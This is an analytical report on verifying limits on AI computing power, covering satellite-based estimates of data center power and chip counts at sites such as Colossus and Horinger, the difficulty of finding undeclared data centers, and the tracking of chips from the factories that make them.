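Builders clear the ground, mark out the halls, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and outer walls. Then they install the cooling and power equipment and test it, a stage called commissioning. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have 10 m pixels and arrive every few days, which is enough to date the clearing of the ground and the appearance of large buildings. Sharper images taken before the roof goes on may show the planned rack layout on the foundations, and so roughly how many racks there will be.

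The last stages of building a data center happen indoors, where satellites can't see them. Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

The Federation checked company announcements against satellite images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced that it had broken ground there on a 100 MW data center with 20 halls. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirmed the groundbreaking, showing the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth.

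On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. A satellite image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and bare ground where the eastern part of the building was to stand. That image alone does not refute the claim, because a lot can be built in 18 days. Later images are stronger evidence against it. They showed crews still working on the foundation layers in late May and early June, and the steel frame only nearing completion around 22 August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

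Khazna had also promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better. Dated images like these would expose a company that exaggerates its progress to attract customers, or a state that understates its progress to evade an agreement.

An owner who converts an existing building skips most of the visible stages, such as clearing land and building a roof, so an analyst who looks only for those may miss the project. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put its Colossus data center into a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the first visible work was a new road on 24 April 2024, and by 2 September the building held about 100,000 H100 chips.

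### Epoch's method, from fans to chips

Epoch AI publishes power and computing estimates for 96 AI data centers. Together, these data centers can supply 15.1 GW to their computing equipment and, by Epoch AI's estimate, hold a little under half of the world's AI computing power.

Its researchers usually find a site through news reports, company statements, permits or social media posts. When they know only the rough location, they turn to satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

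Next they classify the cooling equipment, because the types differ greatly in how much heat each fan can remove, and a mistake can cause a large error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook the fans of air-cooled condensers for those of evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Air-cooled condensers remove less heat because they do not evaporate water.

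The researchers then count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter or the unit's footprint. They predict each unit's cooling capacity from these features, using a statistical model fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and the model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists the towers' maximum water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

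Two formulas lead from heat to electricity:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the servers and network equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

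The last formula turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the rest of each server and the equipment between servers. The formula also requires the chip type, which satellite images don't show. If the owner hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which chips each company bought, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s.

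### How large the errors are

A cooling unit removes more heat when its fans turn faster, and counting the fans does not reveal their speed. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate.

Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity were nearly exact in the two cases where it learned the true figure. When it compared the model's estimates with other figures, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, they were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. One of its older accounts gives a wider range for such comparisons, 67 to 150 percent. Epoch now expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 300 MW, that means an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between about 214 and 420 MW.

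The comparisons probably make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. The largest error was higher at first, and Epoch's researchers then adjusted the model partly to fit the same reference data. The Federation's study isn't independent either, because its author had worked on Epoch's satellite annotations.

Satellite estimates can also be compared with a company filing for Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, described the site in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The filing lists two clusters and a further expansion, with at least 830 MW of server power in total. Adding the usual 14 percent for other IT equipment gives 946 MW, the figure in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The cooling equipment in images from June 2026 suggested about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW, both within about 10 percent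 of that figure. But in July Epoch AI was still listing the site at 1,246 MW, almost a third higher than its later figure of 946 MW.

Even estimates this rough can expose a big exaggeration. On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

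### How many chips are in Colossus?

The first Colossus shows how much uncertainty remains after the calculation. In July 2024, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, marked up a satellite image to show an existing 8 MW substation and the site of a planned one of about 150 MW. A third substation, roughly as large as the second, appeared later, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's May 2025 announcement that xAI had asked for another 150 MW, which would bring its supply to 300 MW.

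The cooling equipment gave a much wider range, about 200 to 500 MW. An H100 is designed to draw up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the other hardware, which makes about 1.3 kW per H100. Then

200,000 kW / 1.3 kW ≈ 154,000 chips

500,000 kW / 1.3 kW ≈ 385,000 chips

xAI stated that it had 200,000, which is within the range. However, the 1.3 kW leaves out the power that the cooling itself uses, and the Federation describes the 200 to 500 MW as a step towards total facility power, which includes it. For whole sites, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5, or 1.75 kW per H100. The range then becomes 114,000 to 286,000 chips. The stated number fits again, but so would 160,000 or 280,000. If xAI had declared 160,000 chips and installed 280,000, the cooling equipment would not have exposed it.

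Later images of Colossus revealed another weakness of estimates based on cooling equipment. In September 2025, workers had removed some of the air-cooled chillers and were still installing the large cooling towers that would replace them. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's computing power by about a quarter, then restored it in November, though the chips had presumably stayed in their racks throughout. A count of fans indicates how many chips a site can run at once, so it is more useful for verifying a limit on computing than a limit on how many chips a state may own.

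### Newer chips change the conversion

The 1.3 kW figure applies only to the H100 and similar chips. In the first cluster at Colossus 2, 110,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips needed about 239 MW of IT power, or 2.2 kW each. Each B200 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt can run fewer B200s than H100s but provides more computing power. If the 200 to 500 MW at Colossus had all gone to B200s, the site would have held about 92,000 to 230,000 chips, with the computing power of 230,000 to 580,000 H100s.

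The next table compares four sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers the Chinese site, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* covers Google's. All the figures are estimates, and those in the last column are calculated by division.

| Site | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | Nvidia H100 and H200 | 278 MW | 200,000 | 720 |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | Nvidia B200 | 239 MW | 278,000 | 1,160 |
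| Google Omaha, September 2026 | Several generations of Google's own TPU chips | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

An analyst who knew a site's exact electrical power but nothing about its chips could be wrong about its computing power by a factor of more than two.

Suppose an agreement limited each data center to 100,000 AI chips, and images showed without error that one site had 180 MW of IT power. At the power per chip used for Colossus, the site could hold about 130,000 H100s, which would violate the limit, or about 83,000 B200s, which would be allowed. A limit in megawatts would be easier to check from orbit, but a state could keep increasing its computing power within that limit by installing more efficient chips.

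Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a better guide than Memphis to what a verifier would face abroad. Epoch AI worked from seven sharp images, company statements and estimates of which chips Huawei could supply. It also assumed that about 76 percent of the rack space was in use, the reported average for the district. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the institute cut its estimate of the site's power from 184 to 170 MW and of its computing power from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. The latest sharp image dated from August, so the revision was probably based more on other information than on anything newly visible. A government could buy or take far more images than a research institute can, but it would still have to guess which chips were inside.

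### Signs that a site is running

A finished building may be empty or only partly in use. In April 2026, a post by Oracle implied that 200 MW was operational at Stargate Abilene, the Texas data center it runs for OpenAI. Epoch AI had expected 600 MW by April 1 and moved that date to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

Ordinary satellite images can hint at whether a building is operating. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan blade is in a different place in each colour and leaves coloured fringes. Epoch AI used these fringes, parked cars and, in one case, water vapour over the cooling towers to judge that buildings at Horinger were operating. These signs show that some fans were turning when the image was taken, but not how hard the chips were working.

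Thermal images should do better, because a working data center gives off heat. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's 3.5 m resolution images can reveal when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before any announcement, and which of its substations and cooling units are under load.

SatVu was selling a service when it wrote this and had no satellite in orbit. Its example was an older image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, from a satellite whose camera had since failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. SatVu also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", although clouds block infrared. It does not compare its images with metered power use. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signs to be visible at a resolution of 3.5 m but leaves the testing to future research.

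The claim about start-up is plausible, but the claim about individual units is less convincing for the smaller ones. A chiller is often narrower than a single 3.5 m pixel, and a large cooling-tower fan is less than two pixels wide, so an analyst could probably see that a row of equipment was warm but not which units were working. Estimating megawatts from thermal images is even harder, because a thermal camera records radiation from surfaces, while most of the heat leaves a data center in moving air and water vapour.

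A cold site would be more informative than a warm one. If two states had agreed to shut down a large data center, and its cooling equipment was the same temperature as its surroundings on every satellite pass, its chips were probably idle, unless the owner had found another way to release the heat. A warm site shows only that something inside is using power. For example, the cryptocurrency mine at Rockdale would look much like a data center training an AI model. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* suggests that the mine is a 700 MW facility.

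Aircraft fly lower than satellites and take sharper pictures. xAI had brought gas turbines to Colossus because the grid could not supply enough power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a small plane in spring 2025 showed 35. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were switched on. A flight with a thermal camera, commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, then found at least 33 of them hot. xAI began removing turbines after public complaints, and in July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

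The Federation argues that satellite images could have supported the same count. This is probably right, since analysts later used such images to count the 12. But the count exposed a violation only because a public permit stated how many were allowed. The plane could also fly over Memphis without xAI's permission, but it would need permission to fly over another country, as flights did under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992.

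### The doubts of Heim and Pilz

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study computing power for AI, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking its spread. They thought it was hard to tell from the images how many chips there were, what type they were or how much power they used. The Federation of American Scientists calls this view conservative, and replies that images can independently verify visible equipment and construction and can support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* contrasts its use of images and permits with an earlier database that relied mainly on company disclosures and press reports. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain said that cooling was a useful clue to power, which could then be related to computing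 and cost.

Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about power. The checks at Omaha and Colossus 2 suggest that analysts can estimate a large site's power capacity well enough to be useful, provided its cooling equipment is outdoors and they classify it correctly. Epoch AI estimates that average power use is 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, but images do not show where in that range a site falls.

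Their doubts about chips stand, because satellites cannot see chips through a roof and none of the replies contradicts this. According to the replies, the number of chips can be worked out from a data center's power once the chip type is known. The chip type has to come from sales records, company statements or inspectors.

Heim and Pilz's argument is also stronger for an arms control agreement than for market research. The companies Epoch AI checked had little reason to disguise their cooling equipment, but a state that wanted to mislead a verifier could install extra fans to make a site's later growth look harmless, or hide cooling equipment under a roof that lets air through. Some designs already hide it by accident. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, so Epoch can't apply its cooling model to it, though one such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium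 chips. Epoch's researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

Images also cannot show who is using the chips or what workload they are running. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large systems are available remotely, for instance through cloud services, so a data center's location does not show whose models it runs. A verifier would have to establish the workload at the site or from its records. In May 2026, xAI's rival Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1's computing power, and Epoch AI assumes that it had started by 1 June. In an image taken two weeks later, Epoch AI found no major changes since February apart from some new solar panels.

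## Whether undeclared data centers can be found

The analysts who counted fans at Colossus and Horinger already knew where those sites were. A state breaking an agreement would not declare its data center, so someone would first have to find it. The difficulty of finding it depends mostly on the size of the site, which depends on what the state wants to train.

### How large a hidden site would have to be

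The size of a training run is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second in ideal conditions. Utilization is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format common in AI training, and 40 percent is a typical utilization. So 10,000 H100s do

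10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

They need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips, at 1.3 kW per chip. Its last column is for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training-run estimate Epoch AI had published by September 2025.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
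|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 145 days |

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024. A violator with 10,000 H100s could match that in about 110 days, but would need four years to match the largest known training run of 2025. With 100,000 H100s, matching the 2025 run would take less than five months.

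The real times could be shorter. Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes almost twice as fast. At the same utilization, 10,000 H100s would then reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years, and 100,000 H100s would reach it in 73 days. Newer chips also need less power for the same work. B200s as efficient as those in Colossus 2 would need about 86 MW to match the computing power of 100,000 H100s, which need 130 MW.

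The relevant row of the table depends on the limit the parties choose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those above 10²². The limits are low because better algorithms and data let developers get more capable models from the same number of operations. But 1,000 H100s, using as much power as a large hospital, could reach the banned level in a month, so the proposal also prohibits any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves a wide margin, but inspectors would have to find illegal clusters that fit in a few server racks.

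### Where detection breaks down

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that any collection of AI chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. This requires keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each task, they try to find the "enforcement breaking point", the site size below which the available measures fail.

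Koopmanschap and Barten first sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements by task. Of the 34 types of measure they list, 15 concern chips already under monitoring, 11 concern new chips and 8 are for finding hidden ones. Two of the proposals contain none of those 8. If the limit falls to small numbers of chips, finding hidden chips is the first task to fail, because a small data center looks much like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the other two tasks to remain feasible, since inspectors can switch off a monitored site as a last resort and only a handful of factories can make advanced chips.

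A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 MW, would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. To remove its heat, it would need an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, equipment that is only economical above 5 to 10 MW. In the US, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would look odd.

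A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, instead of the cooling towers found at larger sites. One with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

Smaller data centers have fewer distinctive features, and there are more buildings they could be mistaken for. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. They were only 70 percent confident in that range, and thought their count was probably too low because it missed many corporate and Chinese sites. Scher and Thiergart put the number at about 500. Pilz and Heim also estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. An AI data center near that size can also pass for any of millions of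 ordinary commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, and that the chances of detection fall sharply below that size. Their main test evidence comes from an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

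The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's detection limit could be anywhere in that range. 10,000 H100-equivalents of B200 chips would draw about 8.6 MW, so the sample doesn't show whether the classifier could find a site that size. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, since software that catches half of small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

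The finding also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think a data center of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, though hiding the larger one would be difficult. They acknowledge that they did not investigate concealment thoroughly. Missing the larger one would matter a great deal for an agreement, because 100,000 H100-equivalents are enough for a training run at the 2025 frontier.

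### How much of the world's AI computing researchers have located

Epoch AI's database gives some idea of how much an open search can find. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimated was roughly 15 percent of all the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered.

The share has since tripled. It was 26 percent at the end of March 2026, when Epoch AI had located 5.2 million of an estimated 20.2 million H100-equivalents. By mid-September it had reached 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3 is 46 percent, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that the true share is between 30 and 79 percent. (Koopmanschap and Barten apply the old 15 percent to the newer total of 20.2 million, which makes the search look less successful than it was.)

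Most of the other 54 percent has not been examined, which does not mean it is hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, particularly American ones, and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. It also warns that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many data centers under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. The unlocated computing power in March 2026 was 15 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill 1,500 sites of 10,000 each, so a hidden site of that size could have been one of many that had not been located.

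The 46 percent also doesn't measure how well a search would work against a state that is cheating. Epoch AI relies heavily on announcements, news reports and permits, but a secret project would make no announcements, and in many countries permits are not online. Epoch AI's researchers also found some sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft data centers they came across while looking for one of Meta's sites in New Albany, Ohio.

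The intelligence firm Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China. The count gives little indication of how many are running, and a search for announcements would miss a hidden site.

### Recognizing a site and finding one

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even a very large data center without knowing where to look, a more pessimistic view than Koopmanschap and Barten's. Small data centers may occupy existing buildings in cities or industrial estates. Software that searches for data centers automatically would need a great many training images and is still mostly an idea.

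These two assessments concern different tasks. Clymer's classifier had to decide whether a building in an image was a data center, which is far easier than finding one building in a country. The Federation's assessment concerned an analyst with no address and a limited budget. Outside researchers discovered 320 Chinese missile silos in 2021, as Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky*, but those silos formed regular grids across open desert, whereas data centers often stand among warehouses and factories. The first researchers to find the silos also knew which kind of dome to look for.

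A government could search far more thoroughly. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres. At $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price the Federation quotes for commercial images, one complete set would cost about $144 million, and images sharp enough to show fans would cost more. At Stanford HAI's estimated pace of 100 square kilometres per analyst per day, about 400 people would need a year to review the set. A superpower could afford that, and it could save time by starting near power lines and industrial areas. The Federation's view is probably right for open research today, but it doesn't show that a determined government would fail to find a 100 MW site. Pessimism is much better justified for a 5 MW site, because analysts might look straight at the building without recognizing it.

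### Power records, suppliers and informants

Other methods could supplement satellites. Scher and colleagues propose locating chips through a combination of intelligence work, challenge inspections, supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, power monitoring and whistleblowers.

**Power records** can reveal a data center because its load is high and steady, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cold stores also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a steady 10 MW load stands out in a utility's records but does not show that the user is running AI. A 1 MW load could belong to a hospital or a large hotel, and a 0.1 MW load is one of very many similar loads.

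The verifier also needs access to the utility's records, and the suspected state may own the utility. A site with its own generators would not appear in those records. Many legitimate data centers now have gas turbines, so the lack of a grid connection is becoming less suspicious. But generators need fuel and give off additional heat, which may be visible to satellites.

**Suppliers' records** led inspectors to Iraq's biological program, and records of chip sales could similarly help find undeclared data centers. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is also traceable, which would leave on the order of a million with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is still high, since a million H100s could complete a training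 run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. Sales records also may not show where the chips are, because a buyer can keep them at any number of sites.

Forecasters reached a similar figure using a different method. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, which supports a scenario where governments agree to restrict AI research, cites the project's median estimate for a secret program as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection.

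**Informants** are less likely at smaller sites because fewer people know about them. Suppose each person who knows about a secret data center has a 0.2 percent chance per year of reporting it. With 500 such people, the chance of at least one report in a year is 63 percent. With 50, it is about 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and fear could keep a whole workforce silent. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and note that they can be used to check many kinds of claim. An employee may also know what the chips are used for, which cameras cannot show.

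Other intelligence methods look less useful for finding undeclared data centers. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building, so little of it can be intercepted. Instruments that detect vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be close to the site, so they could help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground facility, but could not be used to search a country.

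### Adding the chances together

Several weak sources can make a strong search if they fail for different reasons. Let *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ be the chances that satellite images, power records and informants would each expose a hidden site. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)(1 − *d*₃)

If each has a 50 percent chance of finding an undeclared data center, the combined chance is 87.5 percent. A verifier who saw a 20 percent chance that such a data center existed would lower that estimate to 3 percent after the search found nothing.

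Sources are seldom that independent, because a state that carefully hides one kind of evidence probably hides the others carefully too. Suppose each source has a 90 percent chance of exposing a careless violator but only a 10 percent chance of exposing a careful one, and half of all violators are careless. Each source would still expose half of all violators, but the three together would expose 99.9 percent of the careless ones and 27 percent of the careful ones. For a state that would hide a violation carefully, the same fruitless search would only reduce a suspicion of 20 percent to 15 percent.

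Being small makes a data center harder to find, just as careful concealment does. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent because a data center disguised as an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power. That is true of a 50 MW site, but a 1 MW site has modest cooling equipment, a modest electricity bill and a small staff, so all three sources of evidence weaken at once.

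Sources can also depend on each other. Analysts may use images to confirm that a building is a data center, but only after a newspaper report has led them to it. Two informants may have heard the same rumour. A verifier who multiplies together each source's chance of missing a data center, as if the sources were independent, will be too confident that nothing is hidden.

### False alarms

A verifier who follows up every hint will also accuse many innocent owners. Suppose a country has 500 undeclared sites with steady loads above 10 MW. One is a hidden AI data center, and the rest are mines, smelters and cold stores. Each of three independent sources has a 50 percent chance of flagging the hidden site and a 5 percent chance of flagging any innocent one. The chance of finding the hidden site and the number of innocent owners accused both depend on how many flags the verifier requires before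 acting.

| Flags required | Chance of picking out the hidden site | Innocent sites picked out |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 87.5 percent | 71 |
| At least two | 50 percent | 4 |
| All three | 12.5 percent | Fewer than 1 |

The rates are illustrative, because Koopmanschap and Barten report how many data centers Clymer's software missed but not how many ordinary buildings it flagged. If the verifier acts on a single flag, at least 98 percent of the sites it accuses will not be hidden data centers. If it waits for a second flag, it avoids most of the false accusations but misses the hidden site half the time.

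Lowering the limit increases the number of false alarms. If the verifier is looking for 1 MW sites among 10,000 ordinary buildings, the same error rates produce more than 1,400 false alarms with one flag and about 70 with two. The actual error rates would also be higher, because data centers that small are harder to tell apart from other buildings.

### Challenge inspections

Inspectors then have to visit the sites on the list. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site the host has not declared. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such visits. Once inside, an inspector can tell a hall full of AI servers from a refrigerated warehouse in minutes, and can also clear an innocent owner. A host with advance warning could remove some servers, but 10,000 H100s fill about 1,250 servers, and the cabling, chillers and transformers would remain.

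At 18 inspections a year, the number New START allowed, inspectors could visit the four or five sites with two flags within months. Visiting the 71 or so sites with one flag would take about four years, longer than a violator would need for its training run. Parties could agree to more visits, but each one exposes a factory or military building that may have nothing to do with AI. The inspected state would also suspect its rival of inventing flags to look around.

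If the host refuses a visit, the other parties may presume a violation, but that presumption is only as persuasive as the evidence that prompted the request. A government looks guilty if it refuses access to one site with two flags against it, but if it refuses the fortieth request it has received that year, it may have lost patience with the requests.

### Spreading a run over many sites

All these estimates assume that a hidden data center occupies a single site. Chips in a training run constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, which used to require very fast connections within one site. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes work at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed to train across distant data centers by a factor of about 100. Further progress of this kind would make the size of a single building a poorer guide to what its owner can train.

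Twenty of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart consider would hold 100,000 chips. At 1.3 kW per chip, each site would draw 6.5 MW, and nobody has shown that satellites can reliably recognize data centers in that range. A search aimed only at large buildings would miss all twenty sites.

Dispersal also has drawbacks for the violator, which has to equip, staff and supply twenty sites. The verifier needs to find only one to prove a breach. If each site has a 10 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If each has a 2 percent chance, it is 33 percent. These figures assume that the discoveries are independent, but the sites would probably share suppliers, designs and managers. That makes it more likely that all of them stay hidden, but it also means that the first one found could lead inspectors to the rest.

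How long inspectors must keep searching depends on control over new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every chip made after an agreement begins goes straight to a monitored site, inspectors need to look only for chips hidden earlier. A secret project could still use those chips, but could not add to them or replace any that fail. Without such control, a new hidden data center could appear in a country the year after inspectors had searched it successfully.

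## Counting AI chips and watching the factories that make them

An AI chip fits in a suitcase, and satellites can't detect it. But it is easier to track than model weights, which can be copied like any other file. A known manufacturer made and sold it, it normally has a serial number, and it needs several hundred watts to run. An inspectorate could therefore keep accounts of chips, much as the IAEA does for uranium. It would start at the factories, because there are few of them and they are large and fixed in place.

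### What a chip factory reveals

A fabrication plant, or fab, prints the circuits of many processors on a silicon disc called a wafer. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory made in other factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that probably only two or three plants can run the process most AI chips need. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and TSMC dominates the packaging. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips beyond the 14-nanometre generation in 2023.

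*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching for new fabs being built, and using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a fab has shut down. Both look feasible, since an advanced fab takes years to build and needs power and cooling around the clock, but the paper does not test either. Satellites could not show whether a working fab was making AI chips or phone chips, or how many. Counting EUV machines would not show which fabs make AI chips, because the Chinese company SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei with older equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret fab for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Secret fabs would become more feasible if an agreement's limits fell so low that people could exceed them with simpler chips.

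To count chips, inspectors would have to go inside the factory, since monitoring the gate, as at Votkinsk, would miss products this small. Counting wafers isn't enough either, because many of the processors on a wafer don't work. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. Suppose a fab makes 600,000 processors from 10,000 wafers and reports that 60 percent, or 360,000, passed testing. If 70 percent really passed, it has another 60,000 working chips that it can carry out as scrap. South Africa's uranium accounts had the same weakness in their waste records.

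Inspectors could guard against this by watching the testing stage and keeping the scrap under seal. The memory makers' sales records would provide a second count. Each H100 has five working stacks of memory, so 60,000 secret chips would need 300,000 unrecorded stacks. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring every stage from memory production to server assembly, and stopping AI chip production at any plant that inspectors cannot monitor. They expect inspectors to tell AI chips from phone chips easily, because AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

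Taiwan complicates the arrangement, because China claims the island and would object to its signing a treaty as a state. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear plants, which take place under a three-way agreement with the United States even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The opening balance

Production records would tell an inspectorate how many chips ought to exist. For any one country,

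chips that should be there = opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − chips destroyed

The inspectorate would compare this figure with the number of chips it could find. Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, so the opening stock is every AI chip ever made minus those destroyed.

Outsiders can only estimate that total. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue, including $102.3 billion from computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It uses executives' remarks to divide the revenue among chip types, then calculates the number of chips from estimated prices. If these estimates were 10 percent off industry-wide, the world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026 would be wrong by about 2 million. Inspectors with access to manufacturers' records would not have to estimate prices.

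Even an exact count of AI chips would not show where the older ones are, because the manufacturer knows who first bought a chip but not necessarily who owns it now. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a named company. It could attribute about 1.1 million of these to China, but not to anyone more specific.

This old stock matters less as new chips outnumber it. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continued and inspectors tracked every new chip, the old stock would make up about half of the world's AI computing power after nine months and a sixteenth after three years. But an agreement to slow AI down would probably also slow chip production, so the untracked chips would matter for longer, though Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be useful for only a few years.

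### From sale to scrap

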